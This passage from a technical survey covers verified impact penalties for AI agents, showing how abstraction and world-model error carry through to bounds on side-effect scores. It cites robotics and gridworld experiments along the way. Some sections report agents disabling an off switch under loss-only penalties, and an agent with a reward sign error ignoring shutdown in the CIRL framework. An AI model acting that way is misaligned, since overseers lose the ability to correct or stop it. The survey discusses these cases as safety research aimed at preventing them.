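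Schmidt and colleagues choose the blocks by finding which facts about a state are enough to explain a high or low probability of reaching a given target. Their best partitions had small ranges on 10 of 14 benchmarks. They have to solve the full model first, and some runs hit a 12-hour limit. Facts learned from a small version of a model usually kept the number of blocks low in a larger version, but the resulting policies were often worse. They also tried the simpler approach of dropping whole variables that don't matter to the target, but in 38% of their benchmarks this removed nothing because every variable mattered somewhere. With many targets, it would remove even less.

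### A game built from samples

These methods start from a known fine model. Sağlam, Nazeri and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Data-Driven Policy Synthesis via Game Abstractions*, build a game for a system with unknown dynamics, such as a robot moving on a plane, from recorded samples of its position, the control input and its next position. The blocks are the cells of a grid. The method assumes known limits on the random noise and on how sharply the robot's motion can vary from place to place. (What happens when such assumptions about the data fail is a matter for the next section.)

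For each cell and input, the samples give two sets. The outer set contains every cell where the robot might end up. The inner set contains the cells that noise can bring it to from every point in the starting cell. If the robot keeps trying the same input from that cell, it will eventually reach each cell in the inner set. In the merged vase model, Intact would be in the outer set for "reassemble" but not in the inner set, since retrying never repairs a smashed vase.

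The method computes a winning region, which contains the cells from which some policy is certain to visit a goal again and again while avoiding obstacles. Sağlam and colleagues prove that new samples can only enlarge the inner sets, shrink the outer sets and expand the winning region. An impact score could treat each target as a goal and set L = 1 throughout that goal's winning region. If the grid and list of targets stayed fixed, more samples could then lower the upper bound on the score but never raise it.

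The same property saves time, because the program can continue from its previous solution when new samples come in. In the main experiment the robot began with dense data from only part of its map, then gathered samples from five more rooms in turn.

| Room | Update from the previous solution | Full recomputation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.69 s | 173.37 s |
| 2 | 14.86 s | 154.31 s |
| 3 | 11.72 s | 162.81 s |
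| 4 | 12.79 s | 139.54 s |
| 5 | 15.24 s | 79.10 s |

Updating was between 5 and 14 times faster and gave the same winning region. Sağlam and colleagues acknowledge that grids are hard to scale to systems with many dimensions. With ten cells per dimension, a robot described by two numbers needs 100 cells, and one described by eight needs 100 million. An impact score would multiply the work, because every target needs its own winning region.

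## How errors in the world model carry through to a verified bound

The bounds so far depend on the detailed model's transition probabilities, which are estimates. A designer who saw "reassemble" succeed in every test may have given it a probability of 1, although it fails once in a thousand attempts. Errors like this build up over many steps, and a short calculation shows how much they can change a score.

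### From an error in one step to an error in the score

The usual measure of a one-step error is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. For the "reassemble" action it is 0.001. Suppose it is at most ε for every state and action. For a fixed target, let γ be the reachability discount, R the target's true reachability, R̂ its reachability in the model, and D the largest difference between R and R̂ over all starting states.

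1. At the target itself, R and R̂ are both 1.
2. Anywhere else, reachability is γ times the average reachability of the next state, under the best action. For any one action, the true average and the model's average can differ because the probabilities differ. This accounts for at most ε, since reachability lies between 0 and 1. They can also differ because R and R̂ differ at the next state, which accounts for at most D.
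3. If the averages differ by at most ε + D for every action, so do their maxima. Therefore D ≤ γ(ε + D).
4. Solving for D gives D ≤ γε/(1 − γ).

Relative reachability subtracts one reachability from another for each target, so each term is off by at most 2D, and so is their average.

Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of result a simulation lemma, and usually state it for the total reward of a fixed policy. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the standard proof overcounts. Step 2 charges a fresh ε at every step, even after the model's prediction has already gone completely wrong. Their more careful count also works for reachability. With probability at least 1 − ε, the model and the world make the same move, and the remaining difference is at most D. Otherwise they part, which costs at most 1. So D ≤ γ(ε + (1 − ε)D),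 which gives

D ≤ γε / (1 − γ(1 − ε)).

No smaller bound holds in general. If the model treats a smashed vase as beyond repair, but each attempt to mend it really succeeds with probability ε, the error is exactly this large. With γ = 0.99, the two bounds give:

| Error per step, ε | Reachability error, simple bound | Score error, simple bound | Score error, tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
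| 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.98 | 0.995 |

An error of 1% per step makes the bound useless, since a score can't exceed 1 anyway. The tighter formula helps most when errors are large, but neither formula is very informative then. Errors affect attainable utility in the same way, on a different scale. If auxiliary rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a value can reach 100, and ε = 0.0001 can change it by about 1.

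A designer can often get a much tighter bound for a particular model. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) presents a program that computes lower and upper limits on a value over a set of possible models, such as all those within a given distance of the estimate. It solves problems with a million states in under a minute. For the vase that comes apart, with ε = 0.001, the estimated model gives taking it apart a score of 0.003, and the general bound allows the true score to be as high as 0.18. In the worst model within that distance, "reassemble" fails once in a thousand attempts and leaves the vase smashed. The reachability of Intact then falls only from 0.990 to 0.989, and the score rises to about 0.004. The general bound is so much higher because it allows for targets that the agent can reach only by repeatedly trying something unlikely.

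### Why undiscounted reachability has no such bound

Suppose a model gives a smashed vase no chance of repair, but each attempt really succeeds with probability one in a billion, so the error ε is 0.000000001. Without a discount, the reachability of an intact vase is 0 in the model and 1 in reality, because an agent that keeps trying eventually succeeds. If Intact and Smashed are the only targets, smashing the vase scores 1/2 in the model and 0 in reality. At one attempt per second, the repair would take about 32 years on average. With γ = 0.99, the true reachability is about one ten-millionth, so the true score is close to the model's 1/2.

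The opposite error hides real losses. A neural network that produces probabilities with the usual softmax never outputs exactly 0. If a world model draws its next state from such a network, every state the network can represent is reachable from every other, and every undiscounted score is 0.

Meggendorfer and colleagues give an example in which a process reaches its goal with probability p at each step, falls into a dead end with probability p², and otherwise stays where it is. For p > 0, its chance of ever reaching the goal is 1/(1 + p), which is close to 1 when p is tiny, but at p = 0 the chance is 0. They prove that values jump like this only when a probability dropping to zero changes which states are reachable. If the designer knows every possible successor of each action, and only the probabilities are uncertain, undiscounted values change continuously.

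A value that changes continuously with the transition probabilities can still change a lot. According to *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games* (2011), if two Markov chains allow the same transitions and their probabilities differ by a relative error of at most r, their values differ by at most (1 + r)^(2|S|) − 1 for any discount factor, where |S| is the number of states. With five states and r = 1%, this bound is about 0.10. With a thousand states, r must be about 0.005% to give the same bound.

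Knowing the smallest probability that any real transition can have also helps. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) describes a chain that either reaches a goal or starts moving back and forth between two other states. The chance of reaching the goal is 0.5 if those two states have no exit, but 1 if one of them has a rare exit to the goal, and no number of observations can exclude an arbitrarily rare exit. But if every real transition has a probability of at least 0.01, about 500 visits to each state without an exit give 99% confidence that there is none. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) extends this kind of guarantee to models in which an agent chooses actions. By the same reasoning, ruling out the one-in-a-billion repair with 95%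 confidence would take about three billion failed attempts.

So with a discount, a small error in the model causes only a small error in the score. But discounting also removes most of the score's distinction between slow and impossible, and losing a distant target barely affects the score. With γ = 0.99, a target 1,000 steps from the baseline has a reachability of only about 0.00004. If a step takes one second, damage that needs an hour of repair gets practically the same score as permanent damage. Raising γ to 0.999 increases that target's reachability to 0.37, but it also makes the simple error bound for each reachability ten times larger, at 999ε.

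### Blocks whose members almost agree

The same argument covers a merging that is nearly a bisimulation. Suppose that, for each action, the distributions over blocks for any two members of a block lie within total variation ε of each other. The merged model uses a weighted average of the members' distributions, which also lies within ε of each one, whatever the weights. Step 2 then applies to blocks instead of states, and the reachability of a target block is off by at most the same D. If "reassemble" succeeds with probability 0.990 for some members of a block and 0.991 for others, ε is 0.001. If a block contains both a dismantled vase, for which "reassemble" succeeds, and a smashed one, for which it fails, ε is 1 and the bound is 0.99.

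A block can contain very different states even if each is close to its nearest neighbour. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a row of states in which the probability of moving to a particular state rises by ε at each step, from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.001, a block containing all thousand or so states would merge one that never makes that move with one that always does.

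Spork and colleagues survey relaxed forms of bisimulation for Markov chains. Under the best-known one, ε-bisimulation, two related states can match each other's moves up to a probability of ε. The chance that a given event happens within k steps then differs between the two states by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. For ε = 0.001, this is about 0.10 after 100 steps and 0.63 after 1,000. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) gives bounds that also approach 1 as time passes, although the real differences are usually much smaller.

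With no limit on the number of steps, states that are almost the same can have entirely different prospects. Spork and colleagues give an example with three states, any two of which are ε-bisimilar, that reach a goal with probability 0, 1/2 and 1. Three damaged vases can reproduce it:

- one never changes, whatever the agent does
- one is mended with probability ε at each attempt
- one is mended with probability ε/2 at each attempt and ruined for good with probability ε/2.

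One proposal is to give a separate label to states that can't reach the goal, which keeps the first vase apart from the other two. A known result then limits the difference in reachability between those two to their per-step difference times the expected number of steps until the outcome is settled. These vases differ by ε/2 per step and settle after 1/ε steps on average, so the limit is 1/2, which is the actual difference. Discounting has a similar effect to limiting the expected number of steps.

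Even an exact bisimulation can be unsafe if a designer finds it in an estimated model. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) studies a standard measure of how differently two states behave, which runs from 0 for bisimilar states to 1. In one of its examples, an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities moves two states from distance 0 to distance 1. Merging bisimilar states is safe from such jumps exactly when two runs, one from each state, can have their random moves matched so that they meet in the same state with probability 1. Two broken vases pass this test if someone will certainly throw them into the same bin, leaving a single state. They fail it if they lie untouched on separate shelves forever, because a tiny error could make it possible for one of them to be restored. The test takes polynomial time, and in the paper's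 experiments it added little to the computation needed for the distance.

Fatmi and colleagues study an undiscounted distance. For discounted reachability, the bound above applies to any estimated bisimulation, so merging two states based on slightly wrong probabilities changes the score only slightly.

### A worked certificate

Suppose a household robot has a model with 100 blocks and 5 actions, including doing nothing. It predicts one next block for each block and action. The discount is 0.99, the targets are blocks with fixed weights, and the baseline is the state after the same number of idle steps. A verifier proves that, in the model, the score never exceeds 0.05 during a 50-step task. The certificate should bound the score in a real house.

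The designer first has to measure the model error. Each trial puts the real system into a block, takes an action and checks whether the system ends in the predicted block. If a wrong outcome had probability ε, the chance of n trials without an error would be (1 − ε)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/ε. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains its use in drug safety, where it puts an upper limit on the rate of a side effect that no patient in a trial experienced. To show with 95% confidence that ε is at most 0.0001, the robot needs about 30,000 trials without an error for each block and action. That makes 15 million trials for all 500 pairs, and each trial that tests smashing needs a new vase.

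The 95% applies to the whole certificate only if the designer rejects the model after a single wrong outcome anywhere. Suppose the designer instead corrects the pairs that fail and keeps those that pass. If all 500 pairs had an error just above 0.0001, about 25 of them would pass by luck. To keep the chance that any such pair passes at 5%, the designer needs about 92,000 trials per pair, or 46 million in total.

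The trials don't measure the abstraction gap, so suppose the designer can show by other means that members of a block differ by at most 0.0001 for every action. The terms of the bound then add up as follows.

| Term | Size |
|---|---|
| Score in the model, from the verifier | 0.050 |
| Abstraction gap per step | 0.0001 |
| Model error per step, from clean trials | 0.0001 |
| Total error per step | 0.0002 |
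| Error in each reachability | 0.0194 |
| Error in the score, twice the line above | 0.039 |
| Upper limit on the true score | 0.089 |

There is one more way to go wrong. The verifier checked only the states that the model predicts, and the robot's real run or the imagined idle run could end up somewhere else. Each run follows the prediction for all 50 steps with probability at least 0.9998^50, or about 0.99. So the certificate can say, at 95% confidence, that the score exceeds 0.089 at some point in the task with probability at most 2%. It relies on these assumptions:

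- The targets and weights cover the losses that people care about.
- Every real situation belongs to one of the 100 blocks, and the robot can do nothing except the five actions.
- Within a block, neither the hidden details nor the history changes the outcome probabilities by more than 0.0001.
- The trials are independent, and the house behaves like the place where they were run.
- The robot always knows which block it is in.
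- A discount of 0.99 per step gives enough weight to delayed losses.

The assumption about hidden details and history is the hardest to check. It requires the merged model to be nearly Markov, and the five-state example of Vereecken and colleagues shows how easily merging breaks that property. Clean trials limit the average error over the members of the block that the designer sampled. If one shelf in 100,000 is about to collapse, the error on that shelf is 1, but 30,000 trials on random shelves have only about a 26% chance of including one like it.

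If an action has a random outcome, the rule of three no longer applies. Estimating a probability near one half to within 0.0001 at 95% confidence takes about 96 million trials for a single block and action.

### Average error and worst-case error

The derivation needs ε to hold for every state and action, but training a model usually gives only an average error over the data. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a simulation lemma that uses the average error over the states and actions a given policy visits in the model. For reachability, the same argument limits the error to γ/(1 − γ) times that average. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) takes the average over the policy's real trajectories instead. The paper argues that further improvement has to come from how people train the model, because Lobel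 and Parr have shown that such bounds can't be tightened much.

The average error is useful only if the logged data adequately cover the actions the policy takes. Suppose a log contains 10,000 actions, one of which is throwing a vase, and the model is perfect except that it predicts a thrown vase stays intact. The average error is 0.0001, the same as in the certificate, but an agent that throws the vase gets a score of 0 in the model when the true score is about 0.66. Irreversible actions are especially likely to be rare in a log because careful people avoid them.

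Planning makes this worse, because a planner chooses actions by the model's scores. Suppose there are a thousand ways to clear a shelf, all of which break the vase, and the model wrongly gives one of them a penalty of 0. An agent that picks at random will choose that one about once in a thousand tries, but an agent that minimizes the penalty will choose it every time, without having to detect the error.

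A verifier therefore needs different data for the two halves of the score. To show that the agent can still reach a target from its current state, the verifier only has to find one policy that gets there, so the model only has to be accurate along that policy's route. To show that the agent couldn't have reached a target from the baseline, the verifier has to rule out every policy, including those that use an action the model wrongly treats as pointless, so the average error along any one route doesn't help.

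### Low impact with learned objectives

Work on corrigibility, which means letting people correct an agent or switch it off, has produced a guarantee that includes an impact penalty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five objectives: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having low impact and doing its task. They are weighted so that safety takes priority over the task. The low-impact objective extends attainable utility to an agent that can't observe the whole state. It measures how much an action changes the expected value of several auxiliary utilities, according to the agent's beliefs before and after the action. Since the no-op is defined to leave the world unchanged, the agent is also penalized for changes that would have happened without it.

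For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the probability of acting without approval, lying or having any impact is at most C(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model). Here ε_ctrl is how far the agent's plan falls short of the best one, ε_model is the largest error in its learned utility, and C depends on the gaps between the weights. With weights of 4, 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.1, task reward capped at 1, perfect planning and the most favourable value for the theorem's remaining constant, the probability is at most about 0.8% when ε_model is 0.001, which is a useful guarantee if a designer can establish that error.

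The theorem for many steps is much weaker and, as stated, guarantees little about a long task. It requires each safety margin to exceed 2Wγ/(1 − γ), where W is the sum of the weights, with the task weight multiplied by the cap on task reward. The margin for low impact is at most the low-impact weight, and the theorem's rules make W more than 4.5 times that weight. The requirement can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/10, which means an outcome two steps away counts less than 1% as much as an immediate one. The bound also contains the sum of γ^(−t) over all steps, which for such a γ is more than a billion after ten steps.

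The two theorems also assume a limit on worst-case error, over all possible histories, whereas Nayebi's abstract describes each objective as learned to a given mean-squared error, which is an average. A utility model that is accurate on average but wrong about one rare, irreversible action doesn't meet the theorems' assumption. Nayebi presents the remaining problem as ordinary machine learning, a matter of data coverage and generalization, and leaves scaling the impact signal from short chats to agents that run for hours as future work. Nayebi also proves that no procedure can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility, even given an exact description of both. The question becomes tractable over a limited number of steps.

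### Missing features in hand-built models

A model with a missing feature has no useful ε. Suppose a designer leaves out the condition of the shelves, so the model predicts that "put the vase down" always leaves the vase on a shelf. On a failing shelf, the vase smashes, and the model's error is 1. If the designer tests the robot only in a showroom with sound shelves, even 30,000 clean trials don't bound the error on failing shelves.

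*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes the same weakness in guarantees about shutdown. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an agent learns what a person wants by observing them, and earlier theorems gave conditions under which such an agent lets itself be switched off. The paper constructs cases in which an agent with a sign error in its representation of the reward function ignores a shutdown command. It analyzes only sign errors but argues that many others, including a programmer's mistake in the agent's world model, could have the same result. The earlier theorems are still correct, but their assumptions don't hold for an agent built with such errors.

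One remedy is to assume that unknown transitions cannot be undone. The designer gives each action a probability u of leading to an extra state, Unknown. The verifier treats Unknown as a dead end when computing what the agent can still reach from its current state, but has to assume that every target is reachable from Unknown when computing what the agent could have reached from the baseline. Treating Unknown as a dead end in both computations could hide a loss, as it did for the vase that someone had taken apart to clean.

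For well-tested actions with u = 0.001, the reachability of a target ten steps away falls only from 0.904 to 0.895. For an untested action, u is 1, so the action never counts as a way to repair anything, and an agent that takes it gets a penalty close to the maximum. This limits the agent to actions that people have tested. A designer could also set u above 0 everywhere to allow for features that nobody thought of, but u has to stay small. At u = 0.01, a target that no one can reach has an upper bound of 0.50 from the baseline and a lower bound of 0 from the current state, so it adds to the penalty although nothing was lost.

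This remedy can't reveal a loss within a block, since no value of u adds a target. It also requires the designer to recognize which transitions are unknown.

The sampling method of Sağlam and colleagues makes part of that judgement automatically, because a cell enters the inner set only when the data prove that the robot will eventually reach it. The method assumes a limit, called a Lipschitz constant, on how far the next position shifts when the starting position does. This constant can safely be too high but not too low. Suppose a cleaning robot 20 cm from the top of a staircase moves forward and stops 15 cm from it. With a constant of 1 and no noise, the method calculates that the same command from 3 cm away leaves the robot somewhere between 32 cm before the edge and 2 cm past it. In fact the robot falls and lands 300 cm away, at the bottom of the stairs, which is missing from even the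 outer set of possible destinations.

*Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) discusses the same problem for a robot near a cliff, where one small step reduces a significant chance of reaching the goal to zero. The designer could model the cliff as a steep slope, but the constant would be very large. For the staircase it would be at least 18.5, so a sample taken 17 cm away would limit the next position only to within about three metres in either direction. The paper suggests dividing the map along the cliffs and assuming smoothness only within each part, which requires knowing where the cliffs are.

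## What experiments with learned state representations show

An agent usually has to learn its world model, or at least the representation of states that its penalty uses, from data. Experiments show that learned representations can hide irreversible changes and can also make reversible changes look irreversible. The studies described here measured how agents behaved, or how well a representation separated safe situations from dangerous ones. None compared an impact score in a learned representation with the same score in a fine-grained model, so their evidence about impact scores is indirect.

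### Reachability learned from observed paths

In the gridworld experiments of Krakovna and colleagues, the agent learned reachability as it explored. Its table initially listed each state as reachable only from itself. Each time the agent moved from one state to another, the program recorded that step and any longer path it completed. Until the agent had found a path from one state to another, the second counted as unreachable from the first.

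This looks like a cautious rule that could only invent irreversibility. But as with pessimistic transitions, a path missing from the baseline's side lowers the score. In the two-vase room, with no discount and "both intact" as the baseline, the score for breaking vase 1 depends on what the agent has already seen:

| Steps observed so far | Score for breaking vase 1 |
|---|---|
| Breaking vase 1 | 1/4 |
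| Also breaking vase 2 while vase 1 is intact | 2/4 |
| Also breaking vase 1 after vase 2 | 3/4 |
| Also breaking vase 2 after vase 1 | 2/4 |

The exact score is 2/4. The first estimate is too low because the agent doesn't yet know that it could have broken vase 2 instead. The third is too high because the agent has reached "both broken" only by breaking vase 2 first, so it wrongly counts that state as lost after breaking vase 1.

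The update rule also assumes a deterministic world, in which one observation is enough to show that a path exists. If a repair works once in a hundred attempts and the agent sees it work, the table lists the repair as reliable from then on.

Krakovna and colleagues ran each agent for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 runs. With relative reachability, the agent showed the incentives described earlier. It took the sushi when the baseline was the starting state, and with a discount it put the rescued vase back on the belt when the baseline was inaction from the start. Without a discount, and with a penalty that counted only losses, it left the rescued vase off the belt, because taking the vase off is reversible and so was not penalized. The box results were the same for every baseline.

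The experiments also supported counting gains as well as losses. In a world with an off switch, and with the inaction baseline, penalties that counted only losses let the agent disable the switch, while penalties that also counted gains prevented this.

These are best-case results. Krakovna and colleagues chose the penalty strength separately for each penalty and world, using a performance measure that reflects the designer's true preferences. Someone deploying an agent in a new place wouldn't have such a measure. The worlds are also small enough to calculate every reachability exactly, but the experiments compare the agents' behaviour, not the accuracy of their scores.

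### Learned measures of irreversibility

A table of all pairs of states is impossible in larger worlds. In *Learning the Arrow of Time*, Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to assign each state a number, the potential. Training on data from an agent acting at random pushed the potential to rise from each state to the next, within a limit that kept it from growing forever. Steps that happen equally often in both directions cancel out, so mainly irreversible changes should raise the potential. The penalty for a step is the rise in potential, or zero if the potential falls.

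One test used a 7 × 7 grid in which a vase disappears when the agent walks into it. The potential stayed flat while the agent moved around and jumped by roughly the same amount with each vase lost, so the network had in effect learned to count broken vases. A potential that only counts them, like the earlier abstraction that records the number of broken vases, can't distinguish which vases are broken. Rahaman and colleagues point out that two states can have equal potential even when no path connects them.

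In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, the potential rose sharply when the agent pushed a box against a wall. It stayed constant as the agent moved about, even when it pushed a box around in the open.

The potential reflects what a random agent tends to do, which can differ from what a capable agent could undo. For one version of the training objective, Rahaman and colleagues derive an exact solution, in which the potential of a state is the probability that the random agent is there at the end, minus the probability that it was there at the start, divided by a constant λ.

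For the vase that can be taken apart, suppose every run starts with the vase intact and lasts long enough that the random agent has almost certainly smashed it. The potentials are then −1/λ for Intact, 0 for Taken Apart and 1/λ for Smashed. Smashing an intact vase raises the potential by 2/λ, and taking it apart raises it by 1/λ. So the penalty for taking the vase apart is half the penalty for smashing it, even though the agent can put it back together in one step.

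Rahaman and colleagues chose random data deliberately. They give the example of a network trained on the actions of someone who practises kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery. The network might assign a lower potential to broken vases than to intact ones, and the penalty for breaking a vase would vanish. Random behaviour avoids this, but a random agent explores too little in a complex world.

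Rahaman and colleagues also added irrelevant detail to the state. Random noise made the signal rougher, but the jumps for broken vases remained clear. When they added a clock, the potential followed it, and each step added a constant extra amount. Time stamps cause the same distortion in the two-cell corridor, but here the network learned it from data. An agent with this penalty would be penalized for the passing of time whatever it did. It would also be penalized for other people's irreversible actions, since the penalty compares each state with the one before it rather than with what would have happened anyway.

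Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, trained a classifier instead. According to *When to Ask for Help* (2022), the classifier predicts whether a change from one state to another is more likely than the reverse. Its training pairs come from a limited window of time. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticizes the fixed window for missing changes that take many steps to reverse. For example, if the window covers 10 steps and putting a vase back together takes 30, no training pair would run from the loose pieces to the whole vase, so taking it apart would look permanent. *Learning to Undo* also objects that the method uses one threshold in every state to decide which actions the agent may take, and that a designer has to retune it for each environment.

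### SafeLife and the one-number encoder

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested attainable utility in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have, and the agent moves around the grid and can create or destroy cells. SafeLife has billions of states, compared with dozens in the earlier gridworlds, and a small disturbance can spread across the grid.

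Drawing a random reward for every state, as in the gridworlds, would take far too much data here. The auxiliary reward came from a learned representation instead:

1. An agent acts at random for 100,000 steps while the program stores what the screen shows.
2. An autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and then reconstructs the image from it, learns from these frames. The code is a single number, which serves as the auxiliary reward.
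3. Over the next million steps, another network learns how much of this reward the agent could still collect after each action.
4. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, the agent trains on its task reward minus the attainable-utility penalty, computed from these learned values.

The task reward does not depend on green cells, and the side-effect score measures how much their final arrangement differs from what it would have been without the agent. Disturbing one green pattern adds about 4 to this score. Turner and colleagues compared the penalized agent with one that used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, without a penalty.

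| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalized agent's | Reward, compared with the unpenalized agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, simple version | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create grey cells, more green cells present | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells, with random sources of new cells | 39% | 111% |

The results varied with the randomly generated levels. In separate runs on the simple version, an agent with the same settings earned 98% of the reward and caused just over half the side effects of the unpenalized agent.

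Turner and colleagues also tested a simpler penalty on the number of cells that differ from the start. It caused fewer side effects than the attainable utility penalty in two of the tasks without random sources of new cells, where the agent caused every change in green cells. But it always reduced the agent's reward, and in tasks with random sources the agent usually received no reward.

Here the encoder merges states in the reward but not in the agent's model of how the world changes. Two screens with the same code earn the same auxiliary reward, while the network that predicts future reward still receives the full game state. This resembles the earlier recommendation to use few targets and as many states as the dynamics require. But the merging is drastic, because the program shrinks each screen and converts it to brightness values before encoding it. A green cell and a cell of another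 colour can therefore look the same to the encoder, although the side-effect score counts only green cells.

Turner and colleagues tested codes of 1, 4, 16 and 64 numbers. When a code had more than one number, the reward was a random mixture of them. In most settings longer codes led to more side effects, but every version caused fewer than the unpenalized agent. With a new level in every episode, a code of 16 numbers showed promise, cutting side effects significantly without reducing reward.

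The experiment doesn't separate the effect of merging states from the difficulty of learning, so it doesn't establish that coarser abstraction is better. Rewards based on longer codes were harder to learn, so the penalty probably rested on worse estimates. Turner and colleagues favour this explanation. They were also surprised that one auxiliary reward worked better than four or eight, the opposite of the gridworld results.

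A reward made from a random mixture of the shrunken screen's pixels, with no autoencoder, helped much less on three of the tasks, but it cut side effects by 48% on the task with random sources of new cells. So the learned code usually helped, but a reward not fitted to any data also gave some protection, which fits the original intuition behind attainable utility.

The experiments didn't compare the learned penalty with exact attainable utilities, which nobody could compute for billions of states. The side-effect score measures real damage, but only the kind the game's designers chose to count.

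### Reachability inside a latent world model

Since 2025, robotics researchers have computed reachability inside learned world models to build safety filters. A safety filter checks each action a robot is about to take and replaces any that would make failure unavoidable. In a latent world model, an encoder turns camera images into a list of numbers called the latent state, and a second network predicts how an action changes it. The encoder is a state abstraction because the filter treats all situations with the same latent state alike.

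Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, train a classifier ℓ that is negative for latent states that look like failures. The value of a latent state z is then

V(z) = min(ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′)),

where z′ is the predicted next latent state after action a. If V(z) is negative, failure is certain even if the robot does its best. As in reachability, the calculation looks for the best policy. But a filter has no baseline and a person labels the failures, so V isn't an impact score.

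Nakamura and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that must avoid a round obstacle, a problem simple enough to solve exactly on a grid. They trained the world model on 2,000 trajectories of random driving. The latent filter wrongly classified 0.3% of states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. A filter that learned from the car's true state made these errors in 1.1% and 0.8% of states, respectively. The car could avoid the obstacle from all 250 starting states tested. The latent filter kept it safe in 240 cases and the true-state filter in 246.

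In a second version, the training data contained no right turns, and the filter classified states as doomed if only a right turn could save the car. This is invented irreversibility, and it has the same cause as in the gridworlds, where a path the agent has never seen counts as missing.

### Dangers the camera doesn't show

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) examines hazards that, unlike the obstacle in the car test, are not visible in every image. In one experiment, a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. With only an ordinary camera, the filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. When an infrared camera, which shows temperature, was added, it lifted the pan every time.

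A standard accuracy figure would have hidden much of this difference. A simple classifier labelled 87% of images correctly as safe or overheated from the ordinary camera's encoding, and 97% from the infrared encoding. Most images show safe wax, so a classifier can score well without knowing the temperature. Kim and colleagues also measured how much of the uncertainty about safety each type of image removes, and found 22% for the ordinary camera and 80% for infrared.

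The consequence is worse in a simulated version, where a vehicle heats up inside a hot zone but the ordinary camera shows the burn only after the vehicle leaves. The filter trained on those images learned to keep the vehicle inside the hot zone, where it overheats without any image showing it. An agent with an impact penalty computed in the same latent space would have the same reason to leave damage where its model can't register it.

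The second hardware task used an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera can show a spill but not whether one is about to happen. When the bottle was full, the camera-only model put the chance of a spill below 20% in more than half of the cases where the robot's movement caused one. With a touch sensor on the gripper, the model made this mistake only once in 50 trials.

Kim and colleagues then used conformal calibration to adjust each filter's threshold so that it would let through about 12% of spills. This method sets the threshold using recorded failures and limits the chance of accepting a new one, as long as the new case comes from the same kind of situation. With either filter, the robot then spilled in 14% of 50 trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, the robot using touch poured in 60% of trials and the robot using only the camera in 18%. Calibration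 reduced the spills that the camera-only filter missed but made it block more safe pours, because its model can't tell full bottles from empty ones and the filter has to treat nearly all of them as full.

Extra sensors can also help when they are used only in training. Kim and colleagues trained a model that received ordinary images but had to reconstruct the infrared ones as well. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but earlier than the filter with infrared input and at more variable temperatures. The model had apparently learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but it still couldn't determine how hot the wax was.

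### Dangers the encoder drops

An encoder can also discard information that the camera does provide. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested this with a ball in a simulated maze that has one extra block in a random place. The images show the block, but the ball's position and velocity readings don't. An action is a hazard if the ball hits a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards.

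They compared three ways of getting a latent state for the filter:

- the latent state of a world model trained to predict its own next latent state, which the robot's planner also uses
- the latent state of the same kind of model, trained to predict safety labels as well
- the latent state of a separate encoder trained only on safety labels.

To measure merging, Mootz and colleagues divided each latent space into 100 clusters and the actions into 9 groups, and called each combination a cell. The overlap is the share of safe actions that fall into a cell with at least one hazard. They prove that a filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts none of the recorded hazards must refuse at least this share of the safe actions. The overlap therefore measures how many safe actions the pessimistic rule refuses.

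They also built 600 pairs of scenes with the same ball and the same action. Only the block's position differs, and it makes the action hazardous in one scene and safe in the other.

| | Planner's latent state | Trained jointly with labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Scene pairs in one cell | 100% | 98% | 9% |
| Scene pairs the filter separated | 0% | 10% | 86% |
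| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |

Mootz and colleagues calibrated all three filters to accept about 2% of hazards, and all three did. But the filter using the planner's latent state couldn't detect the block and accepted 15.3% of the hazards the block caused. Its guarantee still held because the 2% is an average over all hazards, most of which involve walls. A bound on an impact score averaged over situations could hide a loss in the same way.

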